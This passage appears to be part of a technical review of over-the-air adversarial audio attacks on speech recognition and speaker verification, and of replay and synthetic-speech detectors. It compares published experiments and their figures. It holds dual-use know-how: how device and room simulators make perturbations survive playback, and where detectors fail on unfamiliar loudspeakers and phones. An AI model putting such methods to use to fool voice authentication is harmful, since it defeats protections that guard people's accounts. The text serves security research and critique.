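*IMPERIO* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) tested room simulation with real playback. The target was Kaldi, a speech recogniser that combines a neural network with a separate search for the most likely sequence of words. The simulator describes a box-shaped room with ten numbers, none of which covers how the loudspeaker or microphone alters the sound. The numbers are the room's three dimensions, three coordinates each for the source and the microphone, and the reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to fall by 60 dB.

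Schönherr and colleagues compared a generic version of the attack with an adapted one. The generic version drew its simulated rooms from a wide range of sizes and reverberation times, while the adapted version used a narrow range around the values for the laboratory where the attack would take place. Each version produced 20 files for each type of original audio, and the researchers played every usable file five times. The word error rate here compares Kaldi's output with the attacker's phrase, so a lower rate means a better attack.

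| Original audio | Generic: word error | Generic: whole phrases | Adapted: word error | Adapted: whole phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 42.2% | 5/20 | 65.0% | 2/20 |
| Music | 61.1% | 1/20 | 63.2% | 2/20 |
| Birdsong | 71.7% | 0/20 | 84.5% | 2/20 |

Schönherr and colleagues conclude that the generic version clearly outperforms the adapted one, and the word error rates support this, especially for speech. But they also say that a real attack succeeds only if the whole phrase is right, and by that standard each version succeeded with six files. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that knowing the room did not help than that it did harm.

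The two versions differed in the ranges of room size and reverberation time, and neither simulated a range of loudspeakers or microphones, so their results are not evidence that an attack prepared for generic devices beats one prepared for a particular phone. According to the paper's text, the adapted version also used an impulse response measured in the laboratory, which would have included the real equipment, but only to check whether a file was ready, not to shape the perturbation.

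The other experiments in *IMPERIO* vary reverberation, distance and obstacles, but do not compare devices. Although the generic attack was prepared for many rooms, its results still depended heavily on the room. With a clear path to the microphone, its word error rate was 40.0% in a lecture room, 55.3% in a meeting room and 74.0% in an office. Schönherr and colleagues nevertheless consider their attack less tied to its surroundings than Yakura and Sakuma's, which they say required the attacker to play audio in the target room during optimisation.

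### Equipment distortion in AS2T

In *AS2T*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) attack speaker recognition models. They name equipment distortion, background noise and reverberation as the three things that can spoil an attack over the air. They model equipment distortion as a convolution with the impulse response of the loudspeaker and microphone, but leave it out of their simulator, which includes only random noise and computed room reverberation. They argue that the devices' effect is small enough for the simulated noise and reverberation to cover.

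The evidence for this comes entirely from simulation. The attack aimed to make ECAPA mistake one enrolled person for another. To imitate playback, Chen and colleagues convolved the attack files with 1,000 computed room responses that they had not used in preparing the attack, and with 325 recorded ones from public collections. These are the success rates for the faintest perturbations:

| Simulated while preparing the attack | Tested with computed rooms | Tested with recorded rooms and equipment |
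|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.3% | 80.0% |
| Random noise | 100% | 99.8% |
| Computed rooms | 100% | 99.9% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

*AS2T* attributes the lower figures in the last column to loudspeakers and microphones, and concludes that their effect is minor. But the rooms also differ between the columns. The computed rooms are up to 50 m long, with up to 59.5 m between loudspeaker and microphone, while the largest distance listed for the recorded rooms is 10.2 m. If the recorded rooms were easier for the attack, the equipment may have lowered its figure by more than the 5.3 points in the first row. Comparing results from the same computed rooms, with and without convolving in a measured device response, would have isolated the equipment's effect.

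The equipment also differs from what a victim would own. The collections used studio and laboratory loudspeakers, measurement microphones and microphone arrays, and the paper lists no phones or laptops. The abstract's claim that the attack remains effective "under various hardware devices" therefore applies to the linear filtering of fairly good equipment.

In the second row, preparing the attack with random noise alone protected it almost as well as simulating rooms did, even though noise contains no information about any room or device. Noise probably forces the optimisation to find a perturbation that depends less on fine detail. This would help against many kinds of distortion, and may explain why the prepared attacks did so well. Such an attack could tolerate moderate differences between devices even if nobody had modelled them. But because every rate is close to 100%, the test cannot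 show which devices bring the attack closest to failing.

### Putting the devices into the simulation

*Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification* (2022) includes loudspeaker and microphone characteristics in its playback simulation, along with noise and the surroundings. Perturbations prepared without the simulation became nearly useless when the researchers tested them with it. Those prepared with it worked about as well with simulated playback as without. But the researchers used the same simulation to prepare the attack and to test it, so the result does not show how well the attack would work on a phone that the simulation models poorly.

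At the other extreme, *Attack on practical speaker verification system using universal adversarial perturbations* (2021) measured the response of a real playback chain and used it in the optimisation. A MacBook's built-in loudspeaker then played the perturbation while a volunteer spoke, and one microphone recorded both. The attack succeeded every time when the volunteer and the target were the same gender. The frequency response of a device pair is evidently little obstacle to an attacker who can measure it, but an attacker who has never had access to the victim's phone cannot do so.

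### A network trained on real playback

A neural network can in principle learn distortions that convolution cannot reproduce. In 2023, *An Initial Investigation of Neural Replay Simulator for Over-the-Air Adversarial Perturbations* proposed training one on audio files paired with recordings of their playback, to model the effects of devices rather than rooms.

The network is a Wave-U-Net, which was first used to separate the sources in an audio mixture. It compresses a waveform in stages, then expands it into a new one, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the first half to the second. The researchers trained it on 39,000 pairs of original files and real recordings of their playback, so that it would take an original file and approximate the recording. They then froze the network and placed it in front of the speaker verification model, so that the optimisation could take into account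 how each change to the file would affect the similarity score after simulated playback.

The researchers tried several ways of measuring the simulator's error. One compared the similarity scores of the simulated and real recordings, which are what matter to the attacker. This measure helped when combined with others but gave poor results alone. The paper reports that the simulator considerably raised success rates in real playback from an Android phone to an iPhone. The researchers expect the method to generalise better than impulse responses do, but the paper doesn't name a second device pair on which to check this.

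The version in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* adds a label called a Replay ID, which tells the network which combination of loudspeaker and recording device to imitate. The group trained it on 9,000 clean utterances and their replayed versions, and kept 1,300 more for testing. The training error compares spectrograms of the simulated and real recordings at $N$ levels of detail:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(L^{(i)}_{\text{SC}} + L^{(i)}_{\text{Mag}}\right)$$

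The first term measures the overall difference between the two spectrograms, and the second measures the difference between their logarithms. Both depend only on the strength of each frequency and not on its phase, which helps determine the exact shape of the waveform. The simulator could therefore match the energy in each band but still produce the wrong waveform. That would matter most for RawNet, which takes the waveform as input.

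Neither paper examines the distortion its simulator produces, so it is unknown whether either simulator learned clipping or gain control. A network can learn gain control only from recordings in which gain control is active, preferably made at several volumes, and neither paper reports the playback volume. A network that always gives the same output for the same file cannot reproduce random hiss.

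The 2025 paper describes the simulator as part of the optimisation, but its printed algorithm gives the simulator a smaller role than it had in 2023. The attack starts from a simulated replay of the original speech, and after each step the simulator is used to check whether the result would still deceive the verification model after playback. Only the verification model determines the direction of each step. The attack continues until the file works after simulated playback, whereas the ordinary attack stops as soon as the file works digitally. Some of its advantage may therefore come from pushing the score further past the threshold. Running the attack for the same number of steps without the simulator would separate this effect from the simulator's own contribution, but the paper includes no such control.

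### Higher averages and wider gaps

The group tested the simulator with nine loudspeaker-phone pairs, at the same prices as those that Wang and colleagues had used for AdvSV. For the white-box attack on RawNet, the average success rate doubled, from 33.5% to 66.9%. Each cell gives the rate without and with the simulator:

| Loudspeaker | $900 iOS phone | $750 Android phone | $310 Android phone |
|---|---|---|---|
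| $300 | 39.2% → 61.6% | 21.6% → 40.4% | 31.0% → 64.0% |
| $90 | 48.3% → 83.8% | 28.6% → 75.6% | 38.9% → 76.9% |
| $50 | 34.1% → 77.0% | 27.5% → 42.7% | 32.5% → 80.0% |

Every pair improved, but the gains ranged from 15 to 48 points, and the gap between the best and worst pairs grew from 26.7 to 43.4 points. The limits of the percentage scale do not explain the wider gap, because the old average was about as far from 0% as the new one is from 100%.

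The $750 phone still gave the lowest rate with each loudspeaker. Its rate rose 47 points with the $90 loudspeaker, but only 19 with the $300 one and 15 with the $50 one, so the benefit depended on the combination of loudspeaker and phone. The simulator may have imitated some combinations better than others, but the paper does not report its accuracy for each pair or which Replay ID the group used for which recordings. If the group prepared a separate file for each pair, the attacker would have to know which phone the victim has. If the group used one file for all nine pairs, the rate should have risen most for the pairs most similar to the simulated one.

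The gaps also widened in the two ensemble transfer attacks that the group repeated with the simulator:

| Attack | Average without → with simulator | Range without | Range with |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack on RawNet | 33.5% → 66.9% | 21.6–48.3% | 40.4–83.8% |
| Ensemble attack on ECAPA | 57.8% → 75.8% | 54.9–60.6% | 68.7–86.9% |
| Ensemble attack on RawNet | 79.5% → 80.8% | 70.9–84.7% | 66.0–91.6% |

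In the ensemble attack on RawNet, using the simulator hardly changed the average success rate and lowered it for three of the nine device pairs. With the $750 phone, success fell from 73.9% to 66.0% through the $50 loudspeaker and from 80.2% to 74.2% through the $90 one. With the $310 phone and the $50 loudspeaker, it fell from 79.6% to 74.9%. Each pair had thousands of recordings, so these drops are too large to be sampling error.

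The white-box attack on ECAPA succeeded practically every time with or without the simulator, so it provides no information about the simulator's value.

### Recordings missing from the totals

The dataset contains fewer recordings of the simulator-based attacks than nine pairs and 5,669 files should produce. The expected number for each attack is 51,021. Subtracting the ordinary attacks from the published totals gives the actual numbers, and the last column works out the success rate if every missing recording had been a failure:

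| Attack with simulator | Recordings | Share of expected number | Reported success | Success if all missing ones failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack on RawNet | 47,264 | 93% | 66.9% | 62.0% |
| Ensemble attack on RawNet | 46,480 | 91% | 80.8% | 73.6% |
| Ensemble attack on ECAPA | 31,465 | 62% | 75.8% | 46.7% |

The paper does not explain the shortfall. Technical faults during recording could have caused it, in which case the reported rates may be about right. But if the group recorded only files that had succeeded in the simulation, the rates cover only the easier cases. In the worst case, both ensemble attacks would have done worse with the simulator than without it, but the white-box attack on RawNet would still show a large gain.

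### Leaving one device out

The group divided the simulator's data by utterance, so the test utterances were new to the network. It reports no test with a new loudspeaker or phone, and does not list the devices used for the training recordings. Since the Replay ID stands for a known combination, the simulator most likely learned the same pairs on which the group later tested the attack. If so, the results show that the attack can be adapted to known devices, but do not show whether it transfers to new ones.

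Transfer to unfamiliar devices is uncertain. In the keyword experiment described earlier, a model trained on two microphones was still 10 points less accurate on a third. A simulator with Replay IDs also has no ID for an unfamiliar phone, so the attacker would have to pick the most similar known device or prepare the perturbation for all the known ones together.

The existing equipment would be enough for a first test. The researchers would train the simulator on the six pairs that exclude one phone, prepare new attack files and play them to that phone through all three loudspeakers. They would do the same for each of the other phones and each loudspeaker, for a total of six rounds. Leaving out a single pair would be too easy, since the training data would still include both devices in other pairs. A harder version would exclude one loudspeaker and one phone, train on the remaining four pairs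 and test on the pair formed by the two excluded devices.

For each device left out, the useful figure is the share of the simulator's benefit that survives:

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{left out}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{known}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $S_{\text{none}}$ is the success rate without a simulator, $S_{\text{known}}$ the rate with a simulator that has learned the device, and $S_{\text{left out}}$ the rate with one that has not. In the white-box attack on RawNet, the $750 phone averaged 25.9% without the simulator and 52.9% with it. If a simulator that had never learned this phone reached, say, 40%, then

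$$R = \frac{40 - 25.9}{52.9 - 25.9} = 52\%$$

and about half of the benefit would come from something other than knowledge of the phone. A value near 100% would mean that the simulator had learned what loudspeakers and phones have in common, and a value near or below zero that it helps only with devices it knows. The ratio is meaningless when the known-device benefit is tiny, as in the ensemble attack on RawNet.

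The comparison would be fair only if all three versions of the attack took the same number of steps and all the simulators were trained on the same number of recordings. Otherwise, a larger margin or more training data could explain an improvement that seems to come from simulating the devices. The researchers would also have to publish the result for every file, including those that fail in the simulation, and play unattacked speech through the same pairs. A convincing test would need many more phone models, some of them cheap, each recorded at more than one volume to reveal the effects of clipping and gain control.

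## Replayed audio and the detectors meant to catch it

A detector that protects a speech model has to classify sound that the loudspeaker and microphone have already changed, so how well it works can also depend on the device pair.

### Two detection tasks

Replay detection asks whether a sound came from a loudspeaker or from a person. A second task is to find a perturbation or a synthetic voice in a recording, however the sound reached the microphone. The two tasks give different answers for a genuine voice played through a loudspeaker:

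| Sound | Replay detection | Detection of synthetic speech |
|---|---|---|
| A person speaking | genuine | genuine |
| A recording of a person, played aloud | attack | genuine |
| A synthetic voice, played aloud | attack | attack |

The second row could describe a thief playing a recording to a bank that identifies customers by voice, or a colleague on a speakerphone in a meeting that a service is transcribing. Error rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies label replayed genuine speech the same way.

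### A detector that mostly responds to playback

Wang and colleagues tested a detector on the AdvSV attacks against speaker verification. It rebuilds each recording with a vocoder, subtracts the result from the original and examines the remainder, which contains less of the voice and the words. It trains only on genuine speech and treats anything too unlike that speech as an attack. These are the equal error rates over all device pairs:

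| Genuine speech in training | What the detector had to find | Single-model attack | Ensemble attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never played | Played speech without a perturbation | 6.66% | – |
| Never played | Attack files, not played | 66.73% | 69.83% |
| Never played | Attacks after playback | 3.49% | 3.20% |
| Played | Attacks after playback | 33.53% | 34.61% |

The first two rows show that the low error in the third row comes mostly from the detector having learned to recognise playback. It was almost as good at flagging played speech that contained no attack, and it could not find the perturbation in unplayed files. An error above 50% means that the detector tended to rate attack files as more typical of genuine speech than genuine speech itself. In the last row, the genuine speech had also been played through a loudspeaker, so playback no longer distinguished the attack, and the error rose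 roughly tenfold. Wang and colleagues conclude that perturbations are harder to detect than playback.

The error also depended on the devices. Each cell gives the rate for the single-model attack, first with unplayed and then with played genuine speech in training:

| Loudspeaker | $900 iOS phone | $750 Android phone | $310 Android phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 3.66% → 55.38% | 1.24% → 19.96% | 1.14% → 9.13% |
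| $90 | 1.27% → 6.76% | 1.02% → 2.27% | 0.67% → 3.74% |
| $50 | 4.27% → 65.13% | 3.85% → 34.48% | 4.06% → 47.67% |

When the training data included played speech, the average error was 4% for the $90 loudspeaker and 49% for the $50 one. That 45-point gap is far larger than the gaps of about 5 points between these loudspeakers in the success of the ensemble transfer attacks.

The 2.27% probably doesn't measure how well the detector finds perturbations, because the same design could not find them in files and playback should obscure them further. A difference between recording sessions, such as a change of volume, could have made the attack recordings from the $90 loudspeaker easy to tell from the genuine ones. The first detector's results weakly support this explanation. Among the loudspeakers, the $90 one gave that detector its highest error on unperturbed speech (8.3% on average) and its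 lowest on attacks (1.0%).

Wang and colleagues also do not say whether they compared each pair's attacks with genuine speech from the same pair. If they used genuine speech from all nine pairs, each figure partly measures how unusual that pair sounds. To rule out both problems, they could record genuine and attacked speech in one session on each pair and compare only those recordings.

Equal error rates for single pairs are also optimistic because each is calculated with a threshold chosen for that pair. A verification service that does not know which loudspeaker an attacker owns has to use a single threshold. In the harder test, the nine rates average 27.2%, but pooling the recordings under one threshold gives an equal error rate of 33.5%.

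### Device quality in the ASVspoof tests

Replay detection has a longer history in ASVspoof, a series of public challenges for detectors that protect speaker verification. The 2019 and 2021 editions included a physical-access test, which covers attacks played to the system's microphone. In 2019, as *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) describes, the organisers simulated the playback. They measured loudspeakers in phones, tablets, laptops and other equipment, at low and high volume, and represented each by a set of impulse responses $h_k$:

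$$g(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} h_k * x^k$$

The first term is ordinary filtering, and the others add distortion. The organisers sorted the 40 measurements into high and low quality by bandwidth, bass limit and distortion, and added an imaginary perfect loudspeaker. Volume alone could change a device's class. An iPhone SE counted as high quality at a quarter of full volume and low quality at three quarters.

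The simulation left out the attacker's microphone on the grounds that loudspeakers distort much more, but the 2021 edition gave reason to doubt that. *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports results for detectors trained on the simulated attacks and tested on real ones in nine rooms. Attacks were harder to detect when the attacker had secretly recorded the victim with a better microphone or played the recording through a better loudspeaker, because better equipment leaves fewer traces. In AdvSV, the most expensive loudspeaker nearly always gave the attack a higher success rate than the cheapest one.

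Each room had only one of the attacker's three loudspeakers, so comparing the loudspeakers also means comparing rooms. Liu and colleagues found no substantial link between room size and detection, which makes the rooms a less likely explanation for any differences, but other properties of the rooms could still matter.

The "genuine" speech in 2021 also came from a loudspeaker, a high-quality one with a fairly flat response that stood in for a person, so a detector that flagged all loudspeakers would have failed. The detectors had to distinguish speech played once through a good loudspeaker from speech that an attacker had then recorded and replayed. This is a useful test of sensitivity to extra devices, but it doesn't measure how often a detector would reject a live talker.

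### Synthetic speech through 109 device pairs

The largest set of device pairs comes from Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*. They played genuine and synthetic speech in six languages through 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone, making 240 recordings of each kind per combination. They labelled replayed human speech as genuine in the resulting dataset, ReplayDF, so recognising playback does not help a detector distinguish genuine from synthetic speech.

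Their best detector had an equal error rate of 4.7% on the original files and 18.2% on the recordings. It uses wav2vec 2.0, a speech network that first trains on unlabelled audio, followed by a classifier called AASIST. The table shows how often it labelled each kind of speech correctly. Four text-to-speech systems supplied the synthetic voices:

| Speech | Original file | After playback | After playback, detector retrained |
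|---|---|---|---|
| Bark | 82.6% | 40.7% | 56.9% |
| VITS | 82.2% | 53.4% | 65.8% |
| XTTS v1.1 | 100.0% | 66.3% | 76.2% |
| XTTS v2 | 100.0% | 59.4% | 73.6% |
| Genuine | 98.3% | 97.7% | 98.6% |

Playback made the detector mistake synthetic voices for genuine ones but hardly changed how it classified genuine voices. Müller and colleagues suggest that playback removes faint traces of synthesis that the detector relies on. Adding noise to the files instead, at 15 to 40 dB below the speech, changed accuracy on either kind of speech by at most about 3 percentage points. This rules out noise at those levels as the cause, so filtering by the devices and the room is more likely.

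For the retraining, they convolved the training speech with impulse responses from the 109 set-ups. The error on played speech fell from 18.2% to 11.0%, reversing about half of the increase that playback had caused. A defender would probably see a smaller improvement, because these impulse responses came from the same devices and rooms as the test, and a defender would rarely have measured the attacker's loudspeaker.

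Quality varied widely across the pairs, with listeners rating some set-ups below 2 on a five-point scale and others above 4. The detector did worse on poor recordings, but its accuracy had a correlation of only 0.42 with the listeners' ratings and 0.51 with a computed quality score. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear relationship with quality accounts for about 18% and 26% of the variation in accuracy, so most of it must have other causes. Müller and colleagues plot the accuracy for each pair but do not separate the loudspeaker's effect from the microphone's. A calculation like the one for AdvSV would need every loudspeaker paired with every microphone, and the 109 pairs cannot form such a grid because 109 is prime.

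The effect of quality here is the opposite of that in ASVspoof. A poor loudspeaker makes playback more obvious but may hide the signs of a synthetic voice, so an attack that uses one could be easy for a replay detector to catch and hard for a synthetic-speech detector.

Müller and colleagues found that the same network misclassified far more genuine speech when it was trained on older collections such as In-the-Wild or ASVspoof 2019. It tended to treat poor sound as a sign of fakery and labelled nearly all the recordings fake, including genuine ones. Half of ReplayDF is genuine, so labelling every recording fake would give 50% accuracy. The network scored 55.1% after training on ASVspoof 2019.

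Part of that failure came from the threshold. The same version had an equal error rate of 34.7% on the recordings, so a better threshold would have given about 65% correct. The scores still partly separated real from fake, but playback had shifted them all towards "fake". A developer who checked only the equal error rate would miss the shift, because that rate is calculated with a threshold chosen to suit the test.

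### When the devices are new

A detector can train on replayed audio, but an attacker may use devices that were not in the training set. In *EchoFake*, Zhang, Huang and Ren (2025) trained detectors on speech played through a MacBook Pro and an iPad Mini and recorded on an iPhone 13 mini and a Samsung Galaxy A54. Combining these devices with two rooms and two distances made 16 conditions. Four new conditions paired an Edifier loudspeaker or a Xiaomi phone for playback with a Xiaomi phone or wired earbuds for recording.

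The best detector's equal error rate rose from 0.27% on the familiar conditions to 11.86% on the new ones. Here replayed genuine speech counts as an attack:

| Speech | Correct label, familiar conditions | Correct label, new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, not played | 99.73% | 88.16% |
| Genuine, played | 99.80% | 67.64% |
| Synthetic, not played | 99.40% | 99.66% |
| Synthetic, played | 99.93% | 97.13% |

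The new conditions also changed the talkers, room and text-to-speech systems, so the overall rise does not isolate the effect of the devices. The second row covers played human speech, so the new text-to-speech systems cannot directly explain why the detector missed a third of it. The devices, room, distance and talkers remain possible causes. The detector had probably learned what playback sounds like on its four training devices rather than in general.

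Training on replayed audio still helped a great deal. The same network had an error rate of 42.9% on the new conditions when trained only on the synthetic speech from ASVspoof 2019.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReplayFactor*, come closer to isolating the devices. Their dataset, ReplayFake-CN, contains about 185,000 recordings of synthetic Chinese speech, played through nine loudspeakers to eight phones and two pairs of smart glasses. All 90 combinations are present. The detector had to choose among four labels (genuine or synthetic, played or not), and the figures below count only the exact label, "synthetic, played", as correct:

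| New in the test | Correct labels | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-speech systems | 96.95% | 3.05% |
| Devices | 83.00% | 17.00% |
| Both | 73.75% | 26.25% |

New devices caused more than five times as many errors as new text-to-speech systems. Together they caused more errors than the sum of the two separate figures (20.05%), which suggests that an unfamiliar device makes an unfamiliar voice harder to recognise. But the three tests used different recordings, so part of the difference could come from the choice of devices and systems to leave out.

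Some of those errors would be harmless in practice. Labeling a played synthetic voice as a played human voice counts as an error in this test, but a system that rejects all playback would still stop the attack. The test contains no genuine speech, so we can't tell from it whether the detector achieves its accuracy by raising more false alarms.

Changing the dataset reduced performance more. He and colleagues trained their detector on EchoFake and tested it on ReplayDF, where every recording is replayed and half the voices are human. They report F1 scores of 38% for human voices and 40% for synthetic ones. F1 is high only if the detector finds most examples of a class and is usually right when it assigns that label. Choosing between the two labels at random would score about 50% on both, although the detector had two other labels to choose from and was given no indication that every recording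 was replayed. Earlier detectors scored at most 8% for human voices and 26% for synthetic ones.

In one example from He and colleagues, the same sentence, recorded on a Huawei phone, lost its high frequencies in different ways through a JBL and a Xiaoai loudspeaker, especially above 4 kHz. They also observed that smart glasses tend to distort the frequency response more than phones do. A detector that treats missing treble as a sign of playback could therefore mistake the live voice of someone wearing such glasses for a recording.

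### The cost to genuine users

Unfamiliar recording conditions can cause false alarms even when nothing has gone through a loudspeaker. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* tested a one-class detector similar to AdvSV's. It turns each recording into a list of numbers $z(x)$ and flags the recording if

$$\|z(x) - c\| > R$$

where $c$ is the centre of the genuine training speech and $R$ is a radius that should enclose most of it. Anything unusual falls outside the radius, whether an attacker or an unfamiliar microphone made it unusual.

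The detector, trained on audiobooks, wrongly flagged 8.0% of other audiobook recordings and 65.7% of genuine speech from YouTube, which has more noise, different compression and different microphones. The paper's best version was trained with some genuine YouTube speech and still wrongly flagged 19.9% of such speech, compared with 2.6% of the audiobooks. It missed 11.2% of attacks.

Those results could have the same weakness as AdvSV's. About 93% of the attack recordings in AdvSV 2.0 had been played through a loudspeaker, but the paper does not describe playing the genuine speech through one for the detection test. The detector may therefore be partly recognising playback. Detection results for individual device pairs would help to check this, but the paper does not report them.

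False alarms matter more than the error rates suggest, because attacks are rare. If a share $\pi$ of all attempts are attacks, and the detector catches a share $d$ of them and wrongly flags a share $f$ of genuine attempts, the chance that a flagged attempt is really an attack is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is an attack. Only 13% of alarms would be real at AdvSV's lowest error rate for the single-model attack, 0.67%. Fewer than 1% would be real at the 11.2% equal error rate of the best AdvSV 2.0 detector. A phone maker could raise the alarm threshold to annoy fewer users, but the detector would then miss more attacks.

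Genuine speech also reaches microphones through loudspeakers, such as when someone joins a meeting by speakerphone or uses a device that amplifies a weak voice. A replay detector that flags this speech is working as designed. Training the detector on more loudspeakers will not change whether that is acceptable, which depends on what the system protects.

Microphone arrays can measure the directions from which sound arrives, which helps detect replay because a mouth and a loudspeaker spread sound differently. This cue depends less on the loudspeaker's frequency response. *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps* (2026) feeds maps of these directions to a neural network with only about 6,000 parameters, and reports competitive results on ReMASC, a collection of real replay recordings from microphone arrays. But this approach depends on the receiving device. *Detecting Replay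 Attacks Using Multi-Channel Audio* (2020) notes that hand-designed spatial features can be difficult to recalibrate for another array. The evidence also covers little hardware. According to *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection*, ReMASC is the only replay dataset with real recordings from four arrays in four environments, and detectors still have great difficulty with environments absent from their training data.
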